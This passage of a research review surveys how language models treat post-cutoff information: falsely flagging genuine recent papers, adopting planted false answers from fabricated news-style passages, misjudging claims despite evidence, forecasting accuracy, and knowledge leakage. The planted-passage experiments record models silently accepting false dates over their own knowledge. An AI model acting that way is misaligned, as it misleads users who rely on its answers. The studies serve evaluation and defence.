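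Most of the genuine references in the main test were to machine-learning papers from 2021 to 2023. The fabricated ones ranged from wholly invented papers to real papers with one word of the title changed or another paper's authors attached. A second test used 148 fabrications and 300 genuine papers from 2024 and 2025. The table adds each model's sensitivity (d′) and threshold (c), calculated from the published rates. A lower c means the model calls references fabricated more readily. Each cell gives the result for the older papers, then the recent ones.

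| Model | Genuine papers called fabricated | Fabrications caught | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 41.1% → 75.9% | 83.7% → 95.8% | 1.2 → 1.0 | −0.4 → −1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14.6% → 76.3% | 61.4% → 93.9% | 1.3 → 0.8 | 0.4 → −1.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0% → 59.5% | 50.0% → 84.4% | 1.3 → 0.8 | 0.6 → −0.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.0% → 25.0% | 47.6% → 62.6% | 1.6 → 1.0 | 0.9 → 0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.7% → 12.0% | 78.1% → 81.8% | 1.9 → 2.1 | 0.2 → 0.1 |
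| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.2% → 7.3% | 75.2% → 71.6% | 2.1 → 2.0 | 0.4 → 0.4 |

GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged three quarters of the genuine recent papers. If 2% of the references in a batch of recent papers were fabricated, only about one in 40 of its flags would be correct. Kim and colleagues call the worst-affected models' predictions on recent papers near-random. That seems too strong for GPT-5.1, because its sensitivity fell only slightly, from 1.2 to 1.0. The main change was that its threshold for flagging was much lower for recent papers. The recent sensitivity figure may be slightly too high, though, because 21 of the 148 fabrications had dates in the future and were easy to catch.

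The two Claude models showed no such change. They may judge unfamiliar papers more sensibly, or they may have seen these papers in training. Kim and colleagues infer that Sonnet 4.6's training text ends no later than August 2025 and Opus 4.7's no later than October 2025. Of the 300 genuine papers, 161 dated from 2024, and several of the 2025 conferences took place before August. Many of the "recent" papers could therefore have been in the Claude models' training text, whereas GPT-5.1's training text ends in September 2024.

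Results from a later OpenAI model provide some evidence that memory plays a part. GPT-5.4, which has a cutoff of August 2025, wrongly flagged 28% of the 2024 papers and 57% of the 2025 papers, compared with 56% and 99% for GPT-5.1. But a late cutoff doesn't prevent these errors by itself. Qwen3-235B has a reported cutoff of June 2025 and still flagged 81% of the genuine recent papers, and GPT-5.4 made many errors on papers published well before its cutoff.

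Kim and colleagues then tested memory directly by giving three models the titles and years of 150 genuine papers from 2024 and 2025 and asking for the authors and venue. They counted a paper as recalled if the model's list of surnames overlapped with the real one by at least half.

| Model | Papers recalled | Called valid when recalled | Called valid when not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | – | 8% |
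| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 87% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29% | 91% | 84% |

Opus accepted most of the papers it couldn't recall, which Kim and colleagues take as a sign of good judgement rather than memory. This is some evidence for their view, but recognising a reference is easier than reproducing it. Many people who couldn't list a paper's authors would still recognise the correct list, and a model could have a similar partial memory. A better test would use papers published after every model's cutoff.

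### Reminders and lookups

Kim and colleagues tested an obvious remedy, which is to remind the model that it has a cutoff. They added a reminder to the prompt for four models and asked for the answer "uncertain" if the reference might be more recent than the cutoff or if the model couldn't confidently recall the paper. The rates of false dismissal below count only the references on which a model gave a verdict.

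| Model | Genuine recent papers called fabricated | "Uncertain" on recent references, with the note | "Uncertain" on older references |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.9% → 0% | 94.4% | 0% → 52.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 80.9% → 0% | 99.8% | 0.2% → 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.5% → 47.0% | 19.2% | 1.2% → 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.6% → 9.7% | 48.9% | 3.3% → 8.7% |

The drop to zero for GPT-5.1 is less impressive than it looks, because the model gave a verdict on only about 25 of the 448 recent references. Qwen gave a verdict on one. Kim and colleagues regard this as mostly blanket abstention and single out Sonnet 4.6 as the only model that became more cautious mainly about recent papers. (Sonnet's starting figure is higher than in the first table because the researchers reran it in July, and the model behind a fixed name can change.)

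But the note asked models to abstain on any paper they couldn't recall, whatever its date, so GPT-5.1 may have been following instructions when it abstained on half of the older references. The note also didn't state the cutoff date, so the models had to rely on their own estimates, which are often wrong by a year or more. A note that gave the date and asked for caution only about later papers would be a fairer test of whether a model can use its cutoff. Anthropic's notice to Claude Opus 5 also describes specific events that the model might wrongly deny, but a developer can do that only for events it knows about.

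Database lookups, another possible remedy, increased false dismissals even on the older papers. When GPT-5.1 could make up to five queries to bibliographic databases, it caught 97% of fabrications instead of 84%, but the share of genuine papers it called fabricated rose from 41% to 48%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, that share rose from 13% to 43% when it had a reference-checking tool. Kim and colleagues found that the models tended to flag a reference as soon as one lookup returned no match.

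Suppose that three databases each lack 15% of genuine papers, and that the gaps are independent. A model that flags any paper missing from at least one database will wrongly flag 1 − 0.85³, or 39%, of genuine papers. If it flags only papers missing from all three, it will wrongly flag 0.15³, or 0.3%. The second policy works less well for very new papers, because several databases take weeks or months to add them, so the gaps coincide. A missing record is therefore least informative for the papers most likely to be unfamiliar to the model.

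Kim and colleagues got much better results by using a rule-based program first and passing only its uncertain cases to a language model. With Sonnet 4.6 as that model, the combination caught 99% of fabrications and wrongly flagged 3.7% of genuine papers. But they had developed the program alongside the benchmark, so they treat this performance as an upper limit.

### Planted answers that models accepted

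Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, found the opposite error. They took 3,629 questions from the collection by Almeida and colleagues. About half concerned events before the tested models' cutoffs, and the rest concerned events from November 2024 to April 2026, after the cutoffs. Each model first answered the questions unaided. It then answered them again with a short passage, which Gemini 3 Flash had written in the style of a news report. There were three versions of each passage:

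- A true passage supports the right answer.
- A false passage supports a planted wrong answer.
- An insufficient passage doesn't contain the answer.

For example, one question is which caucus the US politicians Greene and Gosar tried to form in April 2021. The answer is the America First Caucus in the true passage and the Freedom First Caucus in the false one.

The baseline prompt told the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge, and said that the passage might be incorrect. If the two conflicted, the model was to give the answer it believed. If it didn't know, it was to reply that the answer was not supported. A second prompt, the checking prompt, told the model to check first whether the passage was sufficient, consistent and trustworthy, but also to treat the passage as the primary basis for its decision. Each cell gives the baseline result first, then the result under the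 checking prompt.

| Model | Planted answer adopted, older events | Planted answer adopted, post-cutoff events | Right answer given with a true passage, post-cutoff events |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82.1% → 91.6% | 94.1% → 94.0% | 86.6% → 82.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% → 86.8% | 93.4% → 89.0% | 82.7% → 63.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% → 74.8% | 92.0% → 91.2% | 86.9% → 78.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% → 86.8% | 88.8% → 76.9% | 82.0% → 62.5% |
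| o4-mini | 33.9% → 87.0% | 80.5% → 94.2% | 86.2% → 83.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | 71.6% → 60.9% | 71.6% → 56.0% |

Under the baseline prompt, the six models adopted between 71.6% and 94.1% of the planted answers about post-cutoff events. GPT-5.1's rate rose the most, from 42.7% on older events to 92.0% on post-cutoff ones. Unaided, it answered 78% of the older questions correctly but only 5% of the later ones. On older events, it adopted the planted answer 33% of the time when it had known the right one and 76% of the time when it hadn't. These figures imply that not knowing the right answer accounts for about two thirds of the rise.

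The models treated true and false passages about recent events almost alike. Claude 3.7 Sonnet adopted the passage's answer 71.6% of the time for both kinds, so it was more reluctant than the other models but no better at telling true from false. The models also often invented answers when a passage did not contain enough information. For events after the cutoff, GPT-4.1-mini declined to answer in 27% of these cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 81%, and the other models fell in between. The models could answer at most 10% of the questions unaided, so most of the remaining replies must have been guesses.

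On older events, the checking prompt led all five models tested to adopt more planted answers, and o4-mini's rate rose from 34% to 87%. In most of these cases, the model had answered correctly under the baseline prompt. On post-cutoff events, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick adopted fewer planted answers, nearly always because they declined to answer. But all three lost even more correct answers when the passage was true. Claude's rate of adopting the passage's answer fell by 11 percentage points on false passages and by 16 on true ones. Asking these models to check the passage made them more cautious but no better at spotting falsehoods.

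Lai and Huang argue that the prompt mixes two instructions, one to check the passage and one to give it priority. To separate these, they gave five of the models 902 of the post-cutoff questions with a prompt that gave the passage priority but didn't mention checking. All five adopted about 97% of the planted answers. The checking prompt lowered the rate by between 2 points (o4-mini) and 17 points (Llama 4 Maverick). Giving the passage priority therefore raised adoption, and the checking prompt partly offset this. The prompts also differed in other wording, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate either instruction.

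A prompt that warned of deliberately misleading passages and told the model to prioritise its own knowledge worked well on older events. For each model, it restored between 82% and 99% of the correct answers that the checking prompt had displaced. It helped much less on the 902 post-cutoff questions, where o4-mini had no knowledge of its own to rely on. The model still adopted 75% of the planted answers, compared with 82% under the baseline.

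Gemini 3 Flash both wrote the passages and judged the answers. A second model, GPT-5.1, gave the same judgement on 92% of a balanced sample, but no person checked the judgements. None of the tested models is newer than November 2025, so the exact rates may not hold for current models.

### Why the same model made opposite errors

Both experiments included GPT-5.1, which classified 76% of genuine recent papers as fabricated and adopted 92% of planted answers about recent events. A general tendency to reject or to accept new information can't explain both results.

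A better explanation is that the model lacked the relevant knowledge in each case and gave the reply that the task made easiest. Kim and colleagues asked whether a reference was fabricated, which made "fabricated" a natural answer for anything unfamiliar. Lai and Huang asked for an answer, and the passage contained only one obvious candidate. Both prompts allowed the model to withhold judgement, but it seldom did. In the citation test, it answered "uncertain" for only 2% of the recent references.

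Other results support this explanation. Changing only the wording of the citation prompt shifted a model's rate of false dismissal by 10 to 37 points. With the same 902 questions and false passages, o4-mini adopted 69% of the planted answers under one prompt and 97% under another. Zhang and Stadie used news, as Lai and Huang did, but asked about fabrication, as Kim and colleagues did. The models they tested dismissed nearly half of the genuine reports, so the request to look for fabrications seems to matter more than the subject. This evidence is still indirect, because nobody in these studies gave the same model the same recent items under both instructions, which would settle the matter.

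Probably no model or person could have done well on Lai and Huang's post-cutoff questions, either. Suppose a reader who has seen no other news gets a passage saying that politicians have formed a Freedom First Caucus. The name is about as plausible as America First Caucus, and the passage gives no source. The passage is equally likely to look this way whether its claim is true or false, so reading it closely doesn't change the odds. The chance that the claim is true is the share of such passages that are true.

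Half the passages in this experiment were accurate, leaving aside the insufficient ones. If 95% of the passages that a search tool retrieves are accurate, a model that always accepts them will be right 95% of the time, while one that always declines will miss 95 correct answers for every 5 wrong ones it avoids. Accepting most passages can therefore be sensible. A careful reader would still attribute the claim by writing "according to this report", but Lai and Huang's prompts allowed only the final answer.

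Zhang and Stadie's models were much better at telling invented news from genuine news, but the invented items they judged were whole articles. A planted answer often changes only a name or a number, and a model needs a second source to reject a wrong date, even if it may be able to reject a strange story on its content alone.

However, lack of information doesn't explain every acceptance. One of Lai and Huang's post-cutoff questions asked when Microsoft ended support for Windows 10. On its own, o4-mini gave the right date, 14 October 2025, presumably because Microsoft had announced it years before. Under the checking prompt, it gave the passage's false date, 10 October 2028. In 31 such cases, the researchers asked o4-mini to write down what it knew, compare that with the passage and then answer. It still adopted the false answer in 27 of them, without mentioning its earlier answer or any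 conflict.

### Checking claims against evidence

Fact-checking studies come closer to ordinary use because they supply evidence about a stated claim. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, collected 3,995 true claims about post-cutoff events from Wikipedia's page on current events. They kept only claims that the models had judged wrongly without evidence, then supplied evidence from the sources that Wikipedia cites. These are the shares of claims that each model still misjudged:

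| Model | Still misjudged with correct evidence |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.6% |
| Phi-4 | 75.5% |

Unlike the short passages in the previous experiment, this evidence often failed to correct the models' answers. The figures are worse than they would be for a random sample of news because of how the claims were selected, and the models had to choose between true and false. Even so, an error rate of over 70% with the right evidence in the prompt is a serious case of false dismissal. Gemini 2.5 Flash also flagged most of the genuine recent papers in the citation test, so it may dismiss genuine new material fairly generally in verification tasks.

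But every claim in this test was true, so Llama 3 8B may simply have been easy to persuade. In a separate test, Sun and colleagues gave models false evidence against claims they had judged correctly every time. Llama kept its verdict in only 30% of these cases, the lowest share of the seven models. DeepSeek-V3 kept its verdict in 72%.

False dismissal also has causes unrelated to the cutoff. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) tested four models on genuine articles from a dataset published in 2020. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 called entertainment news fake more often than hard news, by 10 and 9 percentage points respectively, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable difference. Rewriting the entertainment stories in a more sober style had little consistent effect. In a sample of the errors, the models often treated claims about private life as impossible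 to verify or entertainment reporting as inherently unreliable. Models may therefore be biased against a recent celebrity story because of both its date and its genre.

*LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can withhold judgement until there is enough evidence. It uses 4,392 real, fake and ambiguous claims about 737 events in the news in November 2025. Each model judged every claim three times, using evidence published up to three days before the event, up to the day itself, and up to three days after. The correct label depended on the evidence available at each point. Three days before the event, 84% of the claims were labelled "ambiguous" because no available source could settle them, compared with 34% three days after it.

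A model that always answered "ambiguous" would be 84% accurate on the early evidence, more accurate than any of the 18 models tested. The average F1 score over the three labels is more informative, because such a model would score only about 30 out of 100.

| Model | Accuracy, early evidence | F1, early evidence | Accuracy, late evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "ambiguous" | 84% | 30 | 34% |
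| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 64 | 77% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83% | 61 | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79% | 60 | 50% |
| GPT-5.1 | 68% | 54 | 81% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24% | 34 | 69% |

GPT-5.2, which has a cutoff of August 2025, mostly withheld judgement early and gave correct verdicts once the evidence was available. Llama 3.3 70B usually chose "real" or "fake" before anything had happened. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B looked well calibrated at first, but its accuracy fell to 50% once there was enough evidence to settle most claims, so some of its early success probably came from a general tendency to withhold judgement.

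GPT-5.1's early accuracy implies that it answered "ambiguous" for at least 62% of the claims that the evidence left open, whereas it had called only 2% of the recent references "uncertain". It can evidently withhold judgement about unfamiliar events when the task offers this as one of three ordinary verdicts and supplies dated evidence. The result is partly due to that format, which a user who pastes a surprising news story into a chat is unlikely to reproduce.

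## Forecasting experiments: does confidence stay accurate as the world moves on?

In the fact-checking tests, GPT-5.2 could usually withhold judgement until there was enough evidence, but a forecaster has to state a probability before that evidence exists. No training text contains the answer to a question about next month, so forecasters usually look at what happened in similar cases. This works as long as events follow the old pattern. If models rely too much on familiar patterns, their forecasts should be worst, and most overconfident, when a pattern breaks.

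However, forecasting tests recognition only indirectly, because a model could give an unprecedented event a 2% chance and still recognise it as unprecedented once it happens.

### The Brier score and the status quo

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

BS = (1/N) Σ (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

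Suppose two forecasters estimate, every month for 100 months, the chance that a government will suspend a public chatbot that month. One suspension occurs. The first forecaster always answers 1%. The second answers 20% in five months with warning signs, including the month of the suspension, and 1% in the other 95.

| | Always 1% | 20% when there are warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, the 99 months without a suspension | 0.0001 | 0.0017 |
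| Brier score, all 100 months | 0.0099 | 0.0081 |

The forecaster who always bets on the status quo is ahead until the suspension, then falls behind by only 0.0018. A test of 24 of these months, chosen at random, would have a 76% chance of missing the suspension. If it also missed the other four months with warning signs, the two forecasters would tie, so the chance of ranking them the wrong way round is about 51%.

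The status-quo forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, because a suspension happened in exactly 1% of the months. A standard formula, the Murphy decomposition, shows what is missing:

BS = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is a squared version of calibration error, so 0 is best. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate likely cases from unlikely ones. Uncertainty depends only on how common the event is. The status-quo forecaster scores 0 − 0 + 0.0099, and the one who watches for warning signs scores 0.0001 − 0.0019 + 0.0099. Noticing that something unusual is developing improves resolution, which a calibration score does not measure.

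### Questions written from the news

Dai, Teehan and Ren (2025), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, introduced Daily Oracle, a benchmark that turns each day's news into questions about what was then the future. The procedure for each day from January 2020 to September 2024 was:

1. Pick six articles from large US news outlets, three at random and three on popular topics.
2. Have GPT-3.5 summarise the new events in each article.
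3. Have GPT-4 write two true-or-false and two multiple-choice questions per article, along with the answers and some misleading options.
4. Have GPT-3.5 score each question on seven principles, such as whether the answer was unknowable before publication, and keep questions with at least 13 of 14 points.

This produced 29,988 questions. One asks which player will go on the injured list before the New York Mets' game on 29 May 2024. From the start of the period to the end, average accuracy fell from 65% to 52% on true-or-false questions and from 58% to 45% on multiple choice, where guessing would give 50% and 25%. These are yearly results on multiple choice:

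| Model | Cutoff | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 77% | 78% | 74% | 69% | 62% |
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | 71% | 71% | 67% | 56% | 51% |
| Llama 3 8B | March 2023 | 52% | 54% | 51% | 48% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | 50% | 50% | 44% | 41% | 42% |

Dai and colleagues report that many models' accuracy fell faster after their cutoff, as one would expect, since questions from before the cutoff test memory and later ones test prediction. GPT-4's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 4% a year before its cutoff and 18% a year after, but its accuracy on true-or-false questions fell faster before the cutoff. Across the five models with known cutoffs and both question types, the decline was steeper after the cutoff in only six of ten cases.

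Daily Oracle also counts a refusal as a wrong answer. Mixtral 8×7B scored 36% on true-or-false questions in 2024, well below chance, because it increasingly declined to answer. A model that declined because it recognised it couldn't know the outcome would therefore lose points. The benchmark doesn't collect probabilities, so its results show that a model's knowledge goes out of date but not whether its confidence adjusts.

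Accuracy still fell over time when the models were given the five most relevant earlier articles, although these generally helped if they were recent enough. Accuracy rose to around 90% when the models were given the article a question came from, but most still did somewhat worse on later questions. Dai and colleagues conclude that the models made worse use of the articles because their background knowledge and sense of current language were out of date. Alternatively, the later questions may have been harder, perhaps because GPT-4 wrote them about events after its training cutoff.

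Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) helped to separate these explanations by changing the training text while keeping the questions the same. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, they continued pretraining six open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on web pages collected after the models' cutoffs. Five of the six improved on Daily Oracle questions about events after the original cutoff, and the improvement was larger for more recent events. Five also improved on a separate set of questions, written from pages published after the new training text ended. No training page could have reported those events, so the models had learned something more general than the answers. This supports the view that outdated background knowledge causes part of the decline.

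Some of the gain probably doesn't come from newer knowledge, though. On true-or-false questions, OLMo2-7B improved by 12 percentage points for events after its cutoff, but by 17 points for events before it. Öncel and colleagues attribute the gains on older events to older pages that reappear in newer web collections. The model also forgot a good deal, since its 12-point gain is the difference between the 25% of answers that changed from wrong to right and the 13% that changed from right to wrong.

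### Leaked answers and pretended dates

Testing a model on questions that already have answers is quick, but the answers can leak. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that even weak classifiers could get more than 80% of Daily Oracle's true-or-false questions right by using shortcuts in the questions. The paper also estimates that over 90% of the questions are too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand. For example, only someone who had seen the news story would be likely to ask whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street.

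A model can sometimes work out the answer to a forecasting question just from knowing that the question has been resolved. Suppose a researcher in 2025 gives a model a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that knows the year of the test can deduce that the answer is no, because a yes would not have been certain until 2026. Search tools also leak information about later events, even when restricted by date. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and excluded pages from December 2018 onwards, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic.

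A stated cutoff also doesn't guarantee that a model's training data contains nothing later. A version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 responded that it had no information about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The date may have been a guess, since October news reports had already discussed a possible visit.

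If models could set aside information from after a given date, researchers could test them on past surprises. *ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could do this. In one task, the model had to assume the date was 1 September 2022 and predict Meta's share price a year later. The researchers first checked that the model could recall the real price, then counted any prediction within 3% of it as a leak. Models kept leaking later information under all five prompt styles, including one that had them check their own answers.

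Another task exaggerates the problem because its questions prompt the model to break the rule. Each requests the exact date of an event, such as a disaster, that hasn't yet happened on the date the model is pretending it is, so the only acceptable response is to decline.

How well models follow instructions to ignore later knowledge also depends on wording. Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, found fewer leaks of later knowledge with "Use only information available before" a date than with "Assume today is" that date, and fewer when the instruction came before the question. More capable models didn't leak less. Training two small models to criticise answers that used later knowledge cut leaks by about 40 percentage points but did not eliminate them. To find out how a model would have judged the first reports of COVID-19, researchers would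 need one whose training text really ended before the pandemic. The alternative is to ask current models about events that haven't happened yet.

### Confidence on market questions

Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, supply large numbers of questions with clear outcomes. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models 3,000 questions from the market Polymarket, without search or any other information. These are the scores on questions that resolved on or after 30 June 2025:

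| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.210 |
| The average rate of "yes", for every question | 0.216 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.234 |

The Claude models were only slightly better than a forecaster who gave every question the same probability, and newer versions were no better than older ones. Even this small advantage may be overstated, because three of the four Claude models could have seen some of the answers in training. Li and colleagues treat all these questions as coming after the models' cutoffs, but they list later cutoffs for those three, up to January 2026 for Sonnet 4.6.

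The study also gives a rough indication of how models handle important new events. On questions that resolved before 2025, the Claude models did at least as well in heavily traded markets as in quiet ones, but on later questions they did worse in the heavily traded markets. Li and colleagues conclude that prominent events are easy when a model can remember them and hard when they are new. That is plausible, but trading volume measures interest rather than surprise, and people may trade more on close contests. The models' errors were also more alike on the later questions, so asking several models would give less protection against a shared mistake.

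Studies disagree about how well calibrated language models are. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reported a Brier score of 0.227 for Claude Opus 4.5 on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, and found that the models it tested were much worse calibrated than superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. But *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested models on 1,367 Kalshi events and found that selected models were better calibrated than the market. Sport made up 76% of those events. A football match is a new instance of a familiar kind of event, so good calibration on sport is weak evidence of good calibration on events with no precedent.

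### Current standings against people

Systems that can search for news do far better. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters on two kinds of question. Dataset questions ask how a published series, such as a share price, will change, and market questions come from forecasting platforms. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better), and projects that AI will match superforecasters in late 2026.

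It happened slightly sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which the institute considers the better test of judgement about one-off events.

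There are two good objections. First, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has extrapolated since then. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that this compares improving systems with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the problem and planned to collect new human predictions in autumn 2026. Second, forecasters receive the current market price for the market questions, so a system could score well by staying close to a price that reflects other people's judgement. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 of the forecasters on ForecastBench had done worse than that price, and that none had clearly beaten it.

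A tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the frozen baseline by having ten professional forecasters answer new questions alongside the bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports the average score per question of a team of the ten best bots against the professionals, where 0 is a tie:

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
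| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap is far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, but on average the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes a possible exception for conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. AI systems did significantly worse on these about a year earlier, and the experts Alexander spoke to thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters.

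### When growth suddenly stops

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, come closest to measuring what happens when a pattern breaks. They gave about 30 models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, the early part of a series of numbers and asked for a range of later values. In one set of series, a simulated epidemic grew exponentially until a public-health intervention reversed it. In a control set, growth was linear before a similar drop. The researchers then correlated each model's general capability with the accuracy of its ranges. A positive figure means that more capable models did better:

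| Series | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Linear growth, then a drop | +0.61 |
| Exponential epidemic, then a decline | −0.62 |
| US measles cases, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
| US measles cases, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |

The more capable models were better at detecting exponential growth, and they raised their high estimates to match it. Their low estimates barely changed and still included a decline, but their high estimates implied far more growth than occurred.

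A yes-or-no question can hide this error. Suppose an epidemic reaches 1,000 cases a day and then falls to 500. Two forecasters both gave a 60% chance that cases would be above 1,000, so both have a Brier score of 0.36. But the first gave a 10% chance that cases would exceed 5,000, and the second gave a 10% chance that they would exceed 1,000,000. The standard penalty for setting this 10% level too high is a tenth of the gap between it and the actual number of cases, which is 450 for the first forecaster and almost 100,000 for the second. In a strategy game that Merrill and colleagues used as another test, more capable models scored better on yes-or-no questions and worse on the whole range of possible outcomes, even though both scores came from the same forecasts.

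Models didn't always use what they knew about hyperinflation when forecasting. When asked directly about past episodes, they identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases. Yet when Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices in the 1980s, it mentioned that a currency reform could stabilise them but followed the trend anyway, and its central estimates were about seven million times too high. This resembles the failure of models that could classify invented adjectives but didn't apply the rule.

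Some of these tests are biased towards the researchers' conclusion. The researchers chose the data on hyperinflation, house prices and COVID-19 because growth had stopped in each case, so a forecaster who always predicted a collapse would do well on them. The measles data are fairer because they include every usable season from 1928 to 1962. But measles outbreaks always rise and fall, so anyone who knew what the numbers were would have expected a decline. Telling the models compared that the series showed a communicable disease weakened the correlation at 20 weeks from −0.50 to −0.08. Much of that failure therefore came from not labelling the numbers, and real forecasters seldom have to work with unlabelled data.

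### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters of AI progress have mostly made the opposite mistake and expected too little growth. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared earlier forecasts, including Todd's own, with what happened:

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
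| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |

Todd's benchmark forecasts were higher than most. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Most forecasters were right, however, to expect no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

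AI forecasters made the same error. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters said in summer 2026 that AI had only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year. Their general skill evidently didn't help them on this question. But one miss is weak evidence, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. The run of misses in the same direction is better evidence of a bias. Todd gives a plausible reason for it. Progress had sped up in 2024, but in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. This was reasonable at the time, but gave too much weight to the older pattern.

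Such a miss would barely change a system's leaderboard score. A 5% forecast for an event that happens has a squared error of 0.95², or 0.90, but this adds only 0.0018 to the average over 500 questions. A system can therefore match superforecasters overall and still be badly wrong about the few developments that matter most. Scoring AI progress separately would help less than it seems, because the forecasts in the table all depended on how fast AI improved and amount to little more than one surprise counted several times. A convincing test would need surprises from many unrelated fields, along with similar cases in which the old pattern held.

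## Measurements inside the model: signals of outdated knowledge

A model's internal activity can contain information that never appears in its forecasts or answers, as in Laubrock's experiments on authorship. If models also have an internal signal for outdated or unfamiliar information, developers could read it directly and use it to decide when a model should search.

### How a probe works

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a vector, usually of several thousand numbers. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from one of these vectors. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability:

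P(property) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here h is the model's vector, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. Suppose the vector has only two numbers, the weights are 1.5 and −1, and the constant is −0.5. The vector (2, 1) gives a total of 1.5 and a probability of 82%, while (0.5, 1) gives −0.75 and 32%. Training adjusts the probe's weights to fit labelled examples and leaves the language model unchanged. The researchers then test the probe on examples that were not used in training.

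A probe with thousands of weights can easily learn shortcuts, so it matters how researchers split the examples into training and test sets. If the training set includes a question about who governed Pennsylvania in 2023 and the test set includes the same question about 2024, a probe can do well just by memorising the label for Pennsylvania.

Even when a fair test detects a signal inside a model, it shows only that the information is present, because the rest of the model may not use it. Similarly, an engineer could probably work out the day of the week from an office's electricity consumption, but the people who work there don't use it to tell what day it is. To show that a model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the output changes. They can remove it, strengthen it or replace it with the value from another input. None of these tests is perfect. Greatly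 strengthening a signal can affect the output through routes that the model doesn't normally use, and removing a signal may have no effect if the model holds the same information elsewhere.

### Facts that changed after the cutoff

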